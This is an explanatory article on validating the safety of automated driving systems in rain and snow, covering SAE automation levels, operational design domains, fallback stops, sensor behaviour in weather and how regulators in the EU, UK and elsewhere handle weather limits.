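# Safety validation of self-driving vehicles in rain and snow, and why Level 5 depends on it

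## Automation levels, operating conditions and how a vehicle perceives the road

A self-driving vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all of the driving while switched on. Safety validation means showing that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Rain and snow make this harder because they weaken the sensors' signals and the tyres' grip even when no part of the vehicle is faulty. They also limit how far automation can go. A taxi service can still be useful if it closes in storms, but a vehicle meant to drive wherever and whenever an ordinary person could must handle the rain and snow that people drive in.

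### The levels of driving automation

The usual scale of automation runs from Level 0 to Level 5. SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, first issued the scale in 2014, and the current version is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level | Who drives while the feature is on | Who responds when the feature cannot continue | Conditions |
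|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Any |
| 1 | Human, with help in steering or speed | Human | Limited |
| 2 | Human, with help in steering and speed | Human | Limited |
| 3 | ADS | Human, on request | Limited |
| 4 | ADS | ADS | Limited |
| 5 | ADS | ADS | No design limits beyond what a typical driver could manage |

The most important difference for safety is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 feature may steer and hold its speed for an hour on a motorway, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver and must keep watching the road. SAE International's one-page public chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), states that users of such features are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals". If rain hides the lane markings from a Level 2 camera, a human should be there to notice. From Level 3 upwards, the ADS does all the driving, and nobody is responsible for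 catching perception errors as they happen. A Level 3 user does not have to watch the road but must be ready to take over when the system signals.

SAE International applies its automation levels to individual features, so one car may offer Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 in a car park. The level reflects the role the designers intended for the system, regardless of how well it performs. A company that calls its feature Level 4 therefore still needs separate evidence that it works in sleet.

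The driverless services on public roads in December 2026 are Level 4. Alphabet's Waymo had reached 14 cities, including Denver, by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It paused service in San Francisco on 18 November after flooded streets stopped several of its cars (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). It paused service across the Bay Area from 23 November ahead of forecast storms and exceptional tides (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*).

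### A trip on which snow begins

The "limited" conditions in the table are called the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which engineers designed a system to work. An ODD can include places, road types, speeds, hours of the day and weather. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions* (2018), the previous edition of the standard, gives the example of a feature for slow traffic on motorways in fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks.

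Suppose a Level 4 taxi sets out on a ten-kilometre trip across a city. Its ODD covers the mapped streets, by day and night, in dry weather, rain and light snow, but not heavy snow or snow-covered roads. After four kilometres, light snow begins to fall. The taxi is still inside its ODD, though the ADS may slow down and leave longer gaps. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), which sets the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, treats such temporary restrictions as part of a "control strategy", a planned response to conditions such as bad weather or a poor road surface. At the sixth kilometre the snow becomes heavier than the ODD allows, so the taxi is now outside its ODD even though it is still on its route.

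The fallback is the response to an ODD exit or to a failure that stops the system from driving reliably. At Level 4 the ADS must perform the fallback itself and bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. The taxi switches on its hazard lights, pulls over to the kerb, stops and alerts its operator. A Level 3 car in the same snow would prompt its user to take over and, under SAE International's 2018 text, would keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the trade association Alliance for Automotive Innovation, illustrates the difference with a snowstorm, in which a Level 3 system may alert the driver to resume driving, while a Level 4 vehicle moves itself to a safe location. Snow alone would not require a Level 5 vehicle to stop, as long as a typical driver could keep driving in it.

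Unlike most other limits of the operational design domain (ODD), bad weather can reach a vehicle wherever it is. A driverless taxi can turn round before it reaches the edge of its map, but if snow starts during a trip, it must perform its fallback in weather that its designers excluded from normal driving. It has to change lanes and find the kerb with whatever sensing and grip remain. The operator can use forecasts to recall the fleet early, but forecasts miss local squalls. Safety evidence that covers only weather inside the ODD therefore does not show whether the fallback works in the weather that triggers it.

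How good the stop has to be is less settled. SAE International's 2018 text allows anything from stopping in the current lane to driving back to a depot, depending on the failure and the circumstances. The proposed United Nations guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* is similarly open, and its options include stopping in the lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot.

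The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published an objection to this latitude. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a given ADS can reach, then any ADS that can stop at all will reach it, and the distinction between Levels 3 and 4 disappears. The proposed remedy is to distinguish the state an ADS can reach from the state people should expect of that vehicle in that place, disregarding the weaknesses of its ADS. Stopping in the lane is acceptable if a blizzard suddenly makes a narrow road impassable for everyone. But if a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors and the ADS can no longer detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane is a failure, even though it may be the best the system can do.

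Slush on a lidar falls into the same category as the deer. A taxi that stops in a live lane because its sensors have clogged, on a street where human drivers are pulling over without trouble, falls short of Level 4 even if nobody hits it. The proposal acknowledges that engineers cannot always tell where the ADS ends and the rest of the vehicle begins (a brake actuator could belong to either). It is still useful for checking records of winter driving, because "the vehicle came to a safe stop" can describe both cases.

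### From signal to decision

How well the taxi handles any of this depends first on its perception stack, the sensors and software that turn raw signals into a description of the road and the things on it. For example, the stack has to detect a pedestrian who steps off the kerb 60 metres ahead as snow starts to fall.

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction. It is the sensor that can read traffic lights, road signs and painted lines. It does not measure distance directly, so software has to infer a pedestrian's distance from their size or position in the image, or from the difference between two cameras' views.

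Most automotive lidars send out pulses of laser light and time the echoes. Each pulse travels out and back at the speed of light, *c*, so an echo that returns after a time *t* comes from a distance of *ct*/2. For the pedestrian at 60 metres, *t* is about 400 billionths of a second. Measurements in many directions form a "point cloud", which records the shape and position of objects precisely but not their colour.

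Radar does something similar with radio waves, usually near 77 gigahertz, with a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. It measures both distance and speed towards or away from the vehicle, because motion shifts the frequency of the echo by 2*v*/λ, where *v* is the closing speed and λ the wavelength. At 10 metres per second the shift is about 5 kilohertz. Rain and fog affect radar less than they affect light-based sensors, but its picture is coarser, and it may detect a pedestrian and a parked van beside them as one object.

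Next, detection software, now mostly neural networks trained on labelled examples, finds objects in the data and gives each one a position, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Engineers choose a threshold below which the system discards a detection. A high threshold can make the system miss pedestrians who appear only faintly in the data, while a low one lets it accept false detections, such as a cloud of spray, and the vehicle may brake unnecessarily. Snow can lower the scores of real objects and produce false detections at the same time, so a threshold that worked well in clear air may miss more real objects and also accept more false ones.

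Tracking software links successive detections of a moving object into a track. It predicts where a pedestrian should be a fraction of a second later, compares the prediction with the new detection and corrects its estimate. This gives the pedestrian's speed and direction, which a single detection from a camera or an ordinary lidar cannot provide. The track survives if snowflakes hide the pedestrian for two frames, but the software may drop it and have to start again if they hide her for a second or more.

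Sensor fusion either merges each sensor's finished detections or feeds data from all the sensors into one network. Its value depends on the sensors failing at different times, but bad weather can make them fail together. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss a pedestrian 1% of the time. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss her in one of 10,000 cases. But suppose snow squalls fill 1% of the driving time, and each sensor misses half of all pedestrians during a squall and 0.5% otherwise. Each sensor's overall miss rate is still about 1%, but during a squall both miss the same pedestrian a quarter of the time. This raises the combined miss rate to about one in 400, some 25 times higher than if the misses were independent. The figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any two sensors that the same weather degrades.

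Localisation establishes where the vehicle is. Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres among tall buildings, which is too inaccurate for keeping to a lane. Many systems therefore match lidar and camera data against a stored map, and use wheel-speed and motion sensors to fill the gaps. Snow makes this matching harder because it hides road markings and kerbs, and ploughs leave banks that are not on the map.

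Planning software then estimates where each object on the list will go and chooses a path and speed, which should mean braking for the pedestrian.

### What bad weather damages

Rain and snow can impair a vehicle's sensing, reduce its ability to steer and brake, and disable the functions that should detect either problem. Engineers have to examine these three effects separately, since one can occur without the others. Dense fog over a dry road shortens the range of the sensors but doesn't affect the brakes. On a clear morning after freezing rain, the sensors may work perfectly on a vehicle that can hardly stop.

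A vehicle takes longer to stop on a slippery road, so it must detect pedestrians earlier. A detection range that is ample on dry asphalt can be too short on ice, even if the sensor works just as well. Developers therefore try to make vehicles recognise the road surface. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes software that distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, a vehicle that adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less traction, and heated, self-cleaning sensors. This is the company's own account, and Waymo published no error rates with it.

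Degradation detection, which is how a vehicle detects that its sensing has become too poor to rely on, is the least visible of the three functions. Under SAE International's 2018 text, an ADS at Level 3 or above is responsible for monitoring its own performance. This is difficult because a camera covered by a film of slush and a camera facing an empty street may both report no pedestrians. Grip is similarly hard to judge, because driving at a steady speed puts little demand on the tyres and so reveals little about how much grip is available.

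The fallback depends on this function. If a taxi detects its loss of range, it can slow down or pull over. Otherwise, it will continue at normal speed with a wrong description of the road, and its ODD limit will have no effect, however carefully its designers wrote it.

### Verification, validation and the kinds of evidence

None of these cases requires a component to break. The European Commission's rules separate "functional safety", which concerns malfunctions, from "operational safety", which covers hazards that arise without any fault, and they list fog and rain among the causes. Engineers call a circumstance that produces such a hazard a triggering condition, and a search for broken parts will not find it.

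Meeting a specification is not enough to show that a self-driving vehicle is safe. Verification shows that a system meets its written specification. Validation shows that the system is safe enough for its intended use, which includes checking whether the specification itself is adequate. For example, engineers can verify a requirement to detect a pedestrian at 40 metres in moderate rain by using a dummy on a test track. To validate the system, they also have to establish whether 40 metres is enough on a wet road at the speeds the vehicle will drive, whether real pedestrians with umbrellas and dark coats resemble the dummy, and whether the rain on the track resembles the rain in the city where the vehicle will operate.

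Regulators have mostly used the human driver as the standard for whether a self-driving vehicle is safe enough. Under the Commission's 2022 text, a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. A United Nations regulation that UN News (2026) reported on in June requires vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must demonstrate their design through simulation, track testing and real-world trials, and keep monitoring vehicles after deployment.

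Evidence about safety in rain and snow comes from several sources. Engineers can use physics to predict how much a given intensity of rain or snow will reduce sensor signals and road friction. In rain chambers and on closed tracks, they can set the weather and repeat it, within the limits of what nozzles and snow machines can imitate. Recorded drives, images with artificial rain or snow, and simulators supply far more scenes, but their realism is open to doubt. Developers can use statistics to calculate how many miles in snow would support a claim about rare crashes. Fleet records show what happens in service, but only in weather in which the operator lets the vehicles run. Investigations of failures can uncover hazards that the tests missed. A developer must then combine this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated operational design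 domain (ODD).

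## Does Level 5 require driving in rain and snow?

Level 5 does require driving in rain and snow, up to the point where an ordinary driver could no longer reasonably drive. Four steps lead from this definition to the need for safety evidence in bad weather:

1. A Level 5 ADS has no design-based weather limits. It must work in all driver-manageable conditions, meaning road conditions in which a typically skilled human could reasonably drive.
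2. People can reasonably drive in rain and in ordinary snow.
3. A system designed only for fair weather is therefore not Level 5, however good its safety record.
4. Anyone who claims that a vehicle can drive in a given condition needs evidence that it is acceptably safe in that condition.

If all four steps hold, nobody can justify releasing a vehicle as Level 5 without evidence that it is safe in rain and snow. The first three rest on SAE International's definition and on facts about how people drive. The fourth is a principle of safety assurance, the branch of engineering concerned with justifying claims that a system is safe, and is not part of the definition.

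### The wording of the standard

SAE International's 2021 standard, J3016, defines Level 5 driving as "unconditional". A note in the standard excludes any "design-based weather, time-of-day, or geographical restrictions". The system has to work throughout its region of the world, in any road conditions that a "typically skilled human driver" could reasonably handle in a conventional vehicle.

The same note makes an exception for conditions that no driver could manage, such as a "white-out snow storm, flooded roads, glare ice" (glare ice is a smooth, glassy layer with almost no grip). When these occur, a Level 5 vehicle may perform its fallback, for instance by pulling over and waiting for conditions to improve.

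Even with this exception, the people validating the vehicle have to check that the ADS can detect when the water ahead is too deep or falling snow has become a white-out, and then stop safely. If it stops too late, it may drive into the flood, but if it stops in weather that people drive through, it has a weather limit in practice.

The wording changed little between the 2016 and 2021 editions. In 2016, SAE International required Level 5 systems to work in "all driver-manageable on-road conditions" and listed the same three unmanageable weather conditions. It introduced the list with "i.e."; the 2021 edition uses "e.g.", which makes clear that the conditions are examples. The 2016 note did not mention a region of the world.

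The April 2021 edition is still current. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes the same text under its own number, began revising it with SAE International in August 2023. No new edition had appeared by September 2026, when the British Standards Institution's catalogue listed the shared text as current but under review.

Summaries of Level 5 often omit the exceptions in SAE International's definition. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes Level 5 as operating in all conditions. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) equates it with "unlimited driving everywhere, everytime and under every condition", and for that reason predicts that it will not arrive for decades. No human driver would meet that standard, since people also stop for floods and white-outs. Level 5 may well be decades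 away, but a definition stricter than SAE's is a poor basis for that forecast.

### Which snow counts as ordinary

People do drive in bad weather. According to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Road Weather Management Program* page, more than 740,000 crashes a year happened in adverse weather between 2019 and 2023, over 3,400 of them fatal. Judging the risk per mile would also require knowing how far people drove in each kind of weather, and crash counts don't show which trips were reasonable.

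The Wisconsin Department of Transportation's scale of winter road conditions has a category for roads with long stretches of packed snow and a worse one for roads completely covered in packed snow or ice. Only the category after that is "impassable", and its causes include drifts, deep unploughed snow, low visibility and glare ice, which are close to SAE International's exceptions. On this scale, a road can be completely covered in snow and still be passable, although a typical driver could not always reasonably use a passable road.

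The *Snow Emergency Explanation* from Licking County, Ohio, more directly addresses when driving is reasonable. In the mildest of its three states of emergency, the county asks people to drive carefully. In the next, only those who believe their trip is necessary should go out. In the most severe, the county closes the roads to everyone except emergency personnel, and other drivers risk arrest. Driver-manageable conditions include the mildest state but not the most severe. The middle state is harder to classify because whether a trip is reasonable then depends on its purpose. A nurse going to a night shift and a couple going to the cinema might rightly make different decisions about the same road, but an ADS cannot determine why its passengers are travelling.

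The typical driver also differs from place to place. Many people in Michigan commute through snow that would keep most drivers in Georgia at home. SAE International does not define "typically skilled" by rainfall intensity, snow depth or friction coefficient, so a developer who wants to test against the phrase has to choose those values. Whether Level 5 requires driving in heavy snow is therefore open to argument, but a system that works only in fair weather does not qualify, because typically skilled drivers in any region with a winter can manage steady rain and a few centimetres of snow on a ploughed street.

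### Why the label is not evidence of safety

The driving record of Waymo's early driverless service in Phoenix cannot establish the vehicles' level of automation. The Robot Report, a trade publication, noted that the sun almost always shines there and that Level 5 would also require driving in rain, snow and sleet. A fleet could operate in Phoenix for decades without a crash and still be Level 4 if its designers had restricted it to that city and its weather.

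Conversely, a system designed for all weather remains Level 5 even if it drives badly in snow, because levels reflect the manufacturer's design intention. SAE International gives a similar example, in which a Level 5 feature keeps its level even though it cannot handle a particular road. The 2021 text adds that no complete set of tests could verify a feature's level, and that the standard imposes no requirements and implies no judgement about performance. Manufacturers typically assign a level using what they know from development and testing, but SAE International sets no safety threshold. Read literally, the standard would let a company call its system Level 5 before the system had driven in any snowfall, so buyers could not judge the risk from the level.

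The fourth step of the argument fills this gap by requiring evidence from each condition, because an ADS can have a good overall record and still be dangerous in one of them. In a made-up example, 1% of all driving takes place in snow. Human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles on clear days and 4 in snow, while an ADS has 1 on clear days and 40 in snow. Across all its driving, the ADS has 1.39 crashes per million miles (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 40), against 2.02 for human drivers. Its overall crash rate is about 30% lower than theirs, even though its rate in snow is ten times as high.

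Although the total of 1.39 is better than 2.02, it would fall to 1.03 if the ADS drove only on clear days and people drove themselves in snow. Letting the ADS drive in snow would lower the total further only if its crash rate there were below the human rate of 4, and a developer cannot know whether it is without evidence about snow in particular.

Some of the evidence can come from sensor physics, track tests or simulation rather than miles driven in snow, if there is good reason to think the results carry over to real roads. The fourth step only rules out inferring that a vehicle is safe in snow from the fact that it is safe in general.

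### Four hard cases

A car that completes every trip in snow, but drives at 15 km/h where people drive at 40, still seems to meet the definition of Level 5, because it has no weather limit and reaches its destination. SAE International sets no minimum speed for Level 5. It does allow an automated driving system to restrict its speed while performing the fallback, in a limp-home mode, but a fallback ends with the vehicle stopped, so this allowance does not cover a whole trip. Meeting the definition would not make the slow car safe on every road. It would mostly annoy people on a side street, but on a motorway somebody might run into the back of it.

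A car sold only in a desert region might qualify as Level 5. The 2021 text requires a vehicle to work within its region of the world, and SAE International accepts that a car confined to the United States for legal or business reasons can still be Level 5, even though it cannot cross into Canada or Mexico, because that boundary does not reflect a limit of the technology. A manufacturer that sells only in the desert because its cars cannot see in snow would not meet that standard. The size of the region also matters. SAE International's example is an entire country, and a driver heading north from Phoenix can reach snow at Flagstaff within a few hours.

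The standard is not entirely consistent about business reasons. According to a footnote in the 2021 text, ODD limits may reflect revenue potential or risk management as well as technology, which suggests that a limit adopted for business reasons is still an ODD limit and would make the system Level 4. The easiest way to reconcile the two passages is to ask whether the vehicle could drive safely without the restriction. A company that keeps its cars out of snow because it has not validated them there cannot answer yes, even if it calls the decision risk management.

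A fleet that stays in on five storm days a year could be Level 4 or Level 5, depending on why it stays in. SAE International defines the dynamic driving task as the real-time work of steering, braking and responding to traffic, which excludes decisions about whether and when to travel. An operator can therefore keep its cars in the depot without changing their level. If the county has closed the roads, or too few passengers want to travel, the cars could still be Level 5. If other people are driving to work and the cars stay in because they can't handle the weather, the fleet is Level 4, even though it runs on more than 98% of days. An outsider may not be able to tell which reason applies. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, says third-party testing cannot establish a vehicle's complete operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in, so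 manufacturers must describe it themselves.

A car that needs snow chains can be Level 5 if a person fits them before departure and the ADS then drives as well as a typical driver with chains. Fitting chains is not part of the dynamic driving task, and conventional cars also need them on some mountain roads. If the car needs chains on roads where other cars manage with winter tyres, it falls short of what people can do in a conventional vehicle. An empty car that reaches deep snow halfway up a pass is harder to classify. A human driver could get out, fit the chains and carry on, but the empty car has to stop and wait for help. The standard does not settle whether that wait counts as a weather limit.

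### Definition, law and the market

Under J3016, a system with weather limits does not count as Level 5. People who say Level 5 depends on handling bad weather may mean this, or they may mean that regulators will not allow such a system on the road or that it cannot make money, but those two claims do not follow from J3016.

Regulators do not generally require Level 5. Under the European Commission's 2022 rules, for example, a manufacturer can leave heavy snow out of the operational design domain (ODD) and still apply for approval, but the approval would not cover driving in heavy snow.

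In October 2017, when Waymo announced winter tests in Michigan, its chief executive John Krafcik said the "ultimate goal" was for its cars to drive safely "in all kinds of environments", according to Fortune's *Alphabet's Waymo Plans to Test Self-Driving Cars in Snowy Conditions* (2017). In October 2025, Waymo reported that its system could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that the company was still validating it for snowier weather. Waymo planned to set guidelines for when its vehicles would operate based on local conditions, which is a plan for a Level 4 service with a growing ODD.

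Detroit is now a test of that plan. Waymo began driving there without anyone at the wheel in October 2026, as Kast and Grainer (2026) reported in *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*. Tesla, which is also bringing its robotaxis to the area, is betting that using only cameras will make large fleets cheaper, while Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) suggested in November that success in Michigan's snow and ice could speed up the spread of driverless taxis across the Midwest.

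Operators can overcome the commercial barrier gradually. Each type of snow that an operator adds to its ODD brings more days of service and perhaps another city. A system that handles nine out of ten kinds of snow that a human driver can manage may earn nearly as much as one that handles all ten, but it is still Level 4.

### Is Level 5 worth pursuing?

The best reason to doubt that Level 5 matters is that a Level 4 service with a wide enough ODD could serve nearly everyone on nearly every day without evidence from the rarest and worst storms. SAE International states that the levels are not a ranking, so Level 5 is not "better" than Level 4. The German Federal Highway Research Institute's scale, on which SAE International largely based its own, originally had no equivalent of Level 5.

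Other classifications also have no separate Level 5. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) reviews proposals by the safety researcher Philip Koopman and the driving-technology company Mobileye, which sort vehicles mainly by what the human has to do. Both have a category for vehicles with no human driver. Neither is as widely accepted as the SAE levels, but both reflect what a passenger most needs to know, which is whether anyone in the car has to watch the road.

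Level 4 also has a safety advantage in the short run. FHWA reports that roughly 9% of fatal crashes in the United States happen in adverse weather, so a fleet that never drove in rain or snow could still compete with human drivers in the conditions where most fatal crashes happen. If an ADS is much safer than people on clear days but much worse in snow, keeping it out of snow saves lives.

The case for Level 5 is strongest for people who cannot drive. SAE International points out that only a Level 5 vehicle could meet all the travel needs that a conventional car meets for someone who can drive. When self-driving taxis stop for a storm, a household with its own car loses little, but a blind person who relies on them may miss a hospital appointment. Because the whole fleet stops at once, everyone in the city in the same position is affected. Waymo made a similar point in 2025, writing that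 winter is when riders most need reliable transport.

Even so, a Level 4 fleet that stopped only in the few hours before the authorities closed the roads would serve these passengers almost as well as a Level 5 one. The width of the ODD matters far more to them than the level. Level 5 is useful mainly as a benchmark for how much ordinary driving a given ODD still leaves out.

A Level 4 developer still has to validate its vehicles in bad weather, because a vehicle caught by snow during a trip has to perform its fallback in that snow, which J3016 allows. Suppose a snow squall crosses a city while 500 taxis are on the road, and each needs three minutes at 30 km/h to reach a safe place to stop. Each taxi travels 1.5 kilometres in snow that its designers excluded from its operating conditions, and the fleet travels 750 kilometres in total. The 500 taxis are then parked in the snow, some with passengers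 inside and some blocking the ploughs.

Pulling over in snow requires much less competence than Level 5. A self-driving taxi may be able to creep 1.5 kilometres to a kerb but unable to finish a 20-kilometre trip in the same snow. Its developer still needs evidence that it can drive those 1.5 kilometres safely. Where light snow can turn heavy within a few minutes, the taxi may have to begin its fallback while the road is still easy to drive on.

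## How weather limits are written down and enforced

A self-driving taxi caught in a snow squall can begin its fallback in time only if its designers have stated its weather limit in terms that the vehicle or its operator can check during a trip. Engineers state this limit in the operational design domain (ODD). Standards bodies have defined terms for this, though many are vaguer than they look. Most regulators let the manufacturer choose the limit and then ask whether the vehicle recognises and respects it.

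### Attribute trees and weather classes

An ODD description usually starts from a tree of attributes. The British Standards Institution published one in 2020 as PAS 1883. Its three main branches are scenery (roads, junctions and fixed structures), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements such as other vehicles. Rain, snow, fog and light belong to the environmental branch. An engineer works down the tree and marks the values the system should be able to handle.

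The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, uses the British tree and adds a format for writing the result down. It applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4, and treats the ODD of a Level 5 system as "unlimited". This is looser than the SAE definition, which allows even a Level 5 system to stop for a white-out.

A limit also needs values. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, offered a set in its 2020 lexicon. The values are given here in metric units.

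| Attribute | Classes |
|---|---|
| Rain | Light: under 2.5 mm/h. Moderate: 2.6 to 7.6 mm/h. Heavy: over 7.6 mm/h |
| Falling snow | Light: visibility of 1 km or more. Moderate: 0.5 to 1 km. Heavy: under 0.5 km |
| Fog, by severity | 1: visibility over 1,609 m. 2: 805 to 1,609 m. 3: 244 to 805 m. 4: 61 to 244 m. 5: under 61 m |
| Road surface | Dry, damp, wet, snow-covered, icy (no numerical values) |
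| Road markings | Good, fair, poor (no numerical values) |

AVSC took the rain, snow and fog classes from the American Meteorological Society and the US National Weather Service. The classes therefore match the terms used in weather forecasts rather than the points at which a camera or lidar begins to fail. The heavy rain class has no upper limit, so it includes both 8 mm/h and 80 mm/h. The snow classes are based on visibility through falling snow, so they don't indicate how deep the snow on the road is or how much grip it leaves.

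The surface classes are even less precise. None has a friction coefficient, and packed snow counts as a form of ice. Slush has no class, although AVSC acknowledges that its list is incomplete. AVSC also declined to quantify the condition of road markings, because paint that looks worn to a person may still be legible to a particular combination of sensors.

Software can't easily use limits written in words and tables, so ASAM, an association that standardises tools for vehicle development, has worked on a machine-readable language called OpenODD. In such a language, an engineer writes the limit as a condition a computer can evaluate, such as "rainfall intensity is at most 7.6 mm/h and the surface is dry, damp or wet". A test engineer can then check whether a simulated scenario lies inside the ODD, and a data scientist can calculate how much of a fleet's driving took place near the ODD's limits.

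OpenODD depends on distinguishing the operational domain, which is the actual conditions at a given moment, from the ODD, which is the conditions the designers intended the system to handle. People often confuse the two. When heavy snow falls on a vehicle designed for light snow, the vehicle has left its ODD, but the ODD has not changed. ASAM wants every attribute to have a sharp boundary, with each value either inside or outside the ODD, so that a vehicle can detect when to begin its fallback.

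No ODD description can list every attribute of the world, as PAS 1883 acknowledges, so it needs a default for whatever it omits. A permissive description allows anything the engineer has not excluded, and a restrictive one excludes anything the engineer has not allowed. If the description does not mention slush, a slushy street is inside a permissive ODD and outside a restrictive one.

### A sample weather ODD for a city taxi

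The following invented description uses AVSC's classes and fits the Level 4 taxi that sets out in light snow and must stop when the snow becomes heavy.

| Attribute | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Up to 7.6 mm/h | Over 7.6 mm/h, and any freezing rain |
| Falling snow | Visibility of 1 km or more | Visibility under 1 km |
| Fog | Visibility of 244 m or more | Visibility under 244 m |
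| Road surface | Dry, damp or wet | Snow-covered or icy |
| Road markings | Good or fair | Poor |
| Light | Daylight, and night on streets with working lamps | Night on unlit streets |
| Anything else | | All other weather and surfaces |

It looks precise, and a regulator could file it. An engineer who had to program it would soon get stuck on the rain.

Rain readings depend on where and how they are taken. A gauge at the airport may be dry while a shower soaks the city centre. A rain sensor on the windscreen detects drops on the glass, and the vehicle's speed affects how many land there. AVSC lists several possible sources of weather information, including direct measurement on the vehicle, inference from other data, and messages from other vehicles or the operations centre. Road authorities could also help. CEDR, the association of European road directors, has described a bad-weather case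 in which the vehicle receives information about conditions further down the road and can respond before it reaches them.

AVSC recommends that developers define limits in terms that the ADS can identify or infer, but explains that a vehicle whose published ODD mentions "moderate rain" need not monitor rainfall. The phrase can stand for the degree to which rain blocks the sensors, and is meant to give people a reasonable idea of when the service will run. The limit the vehicle uses may then be something like the share of lidar echoes lost, which outsiders cannot see.

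This is sensible engineering, because lost sensor echoes affect the vehicle more than the measured rainfall does. But it makes the published limit hard to enforce. AVSC warns that its terms may not be suitable for analysing afterwards how an ADS should have behaved. If a taxi hits someone in rain of 12 mm/h, its developer can reply that the sensors were still clear enough and that the 7.6 mm/h figure was only a guide for passengers.

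Whether a taxi exceeds a rain limit can depend on the period over which rainfall is averaged. Suppose rain has fallen at a steady 5 mm/h for an hour and then jumps to 30 mm/h. A ten-minute average passes the 7.6 mm/h limit after about one minute. An hourly average takes more than six minutes, during which a taxi at 30 km/h travels about three kilometres. If the burst lasts only five minutes, the hourly average peaks at about 7.1 mm/h, and the taxi is recorded as staying within its ODD throughout.

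If the averaging period is very short, rain that hovers around the limit would make the taxi pull over and set off again every few minutes. Engineers usually solve this problem with two thresholds. For example, the taxi might leave its ODD when the one-minute average at the vehicle passes 7.6 mm/h, and return only after ten minutes below 5 mm/h. The sample would need a similar sentence for every attribute that can fluctuate.

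A taxi driving at night in rain of 7 mm/h, on a lit street with fair markings, is within every limit in the table but may still be unable to see well enough, because the effects of rain and darkness can combine. Suppose, again with invented figures, that its perception system detects a pedestrian at 80 metres on a clear day, and that moderate rain and darkness each cut that range by 30%. Either one alone leaves 56 metres. Together, if the losses multiply, they leave 39 metres, which is too short if the taxi needs 45.

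If a developer limits each attribute separately, the permitted conditions form a box. The perception model will usually fail to meet its requirement in the box's corners, where several attributes are near their limits at once. The developer can shrink the box until every corner is safe, which excludes a good deal of usable weather, or write conditional limits such as "moderate rain by daylight only". ASAM's plans allow for an ODD divided into parts that need different capabilities. Each added condition makes the ODD more accurate but harder for a passenger or a police officer to understand.

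AVSC defines good road markings as clearly visible "under nominal conditions as defined by the ADS's ODD", so an ODD that allows only good or fair markings is partly defined in terms of itself. Paint that is easy to see on a dry night can disappear under a film of water that reflects the street lamps, and the definition leaves unclear whether those markings still count as good.

The sample allows light snow but excludes snow-covered streets, yet two hours of light snow on cold asphalt will cover a street. Before then, the street may have two wet wheel tracks with slush between them. Ice is a harder problem because, as AVSC notes, black ice may be invisible to both the human eye and a vehicle's cameras. AVSC also notes that freezing rain can occur when the air is slightly above freezing, so a thermometer alone is not enough to detect it. A vehicle may therefore fail to detect that it has driven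 onto ice, even if the developer has excluded ice from its permitted conditions.

### Who sets the limit and who checks it

In every jurisdiction below, the manufacturer writes the first draft of the weather limits. The jurisdictions differ more in how closely an official examines that draft before the vehicle carries passengers.

| Jurisdiction | Who sets the weather limits | Who checks them | What must happen at the limit |
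|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Manufacturer | Type-approval authority, before sale | The vehicle stops in a minimal risk condition |
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Manufacturer | Type-approval authority | The ADS performs its fallback |
| United Kingdom | Manufacturer proposes, minister authorises | Ministers and their agencies | Handover to a person in charge or, without one, a safe stop |
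| California (2018 rules) | Manufacturer | Department of Motor Vehicles, by permit | The vehicle must not drive itself outside its disclosed ODD |
| US federal government | Manufacturer | Nobody before sale | No specific rule |
| Japan (Level 3 cars) | Manufacturer proposes, ministry fixes conditions | Transport ministry | Handover, then a stop if nobody takes over |

### The European Union

The European Commission's 2022 rules contain the most detailed of these provisions. Article 2's definition of the ODD includes "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions". Annex II requires the manufacturer to establish the conditions and their boundaries. The ADS must recognise these conditions, anticipate when it is about to leave them, and respond when one no longer holds.

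Annex II also lists conditions that the ADS has to recognise, including rain, snow, fog, mist, light intensity and road markings, but it does not list ice or lying snow. The list is not exhaustive, and the rules elsewhere mention that a control strategy may respond to the road surface, so an approval authority could still ask about ice. But a manufacturer who reads only the list might prepare good evidence about falling snow and very little about snow on the road.

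At the boundary of its ODD, the ADS must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means stopping the vehicle in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. It must warn its operator, if it has one. It should aim to brake no harder than 4.0 metres per second squared, except in a severe failure. Braking at that rate requires a friction coefficient of about 0.4. Packed snow often provides less, so a vehicle that has left its ODD because of snow may have to plan for a longer stop.

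Once stopped, the vehicle may leave only after its own checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause of the stop has gone. Read literally, this rule means that a taxi that stops for heavy snow must wait for the snow to pass. An operator may ask it to move to a better spot nearby at no more than 6 km/h, which would let a snowplough through.

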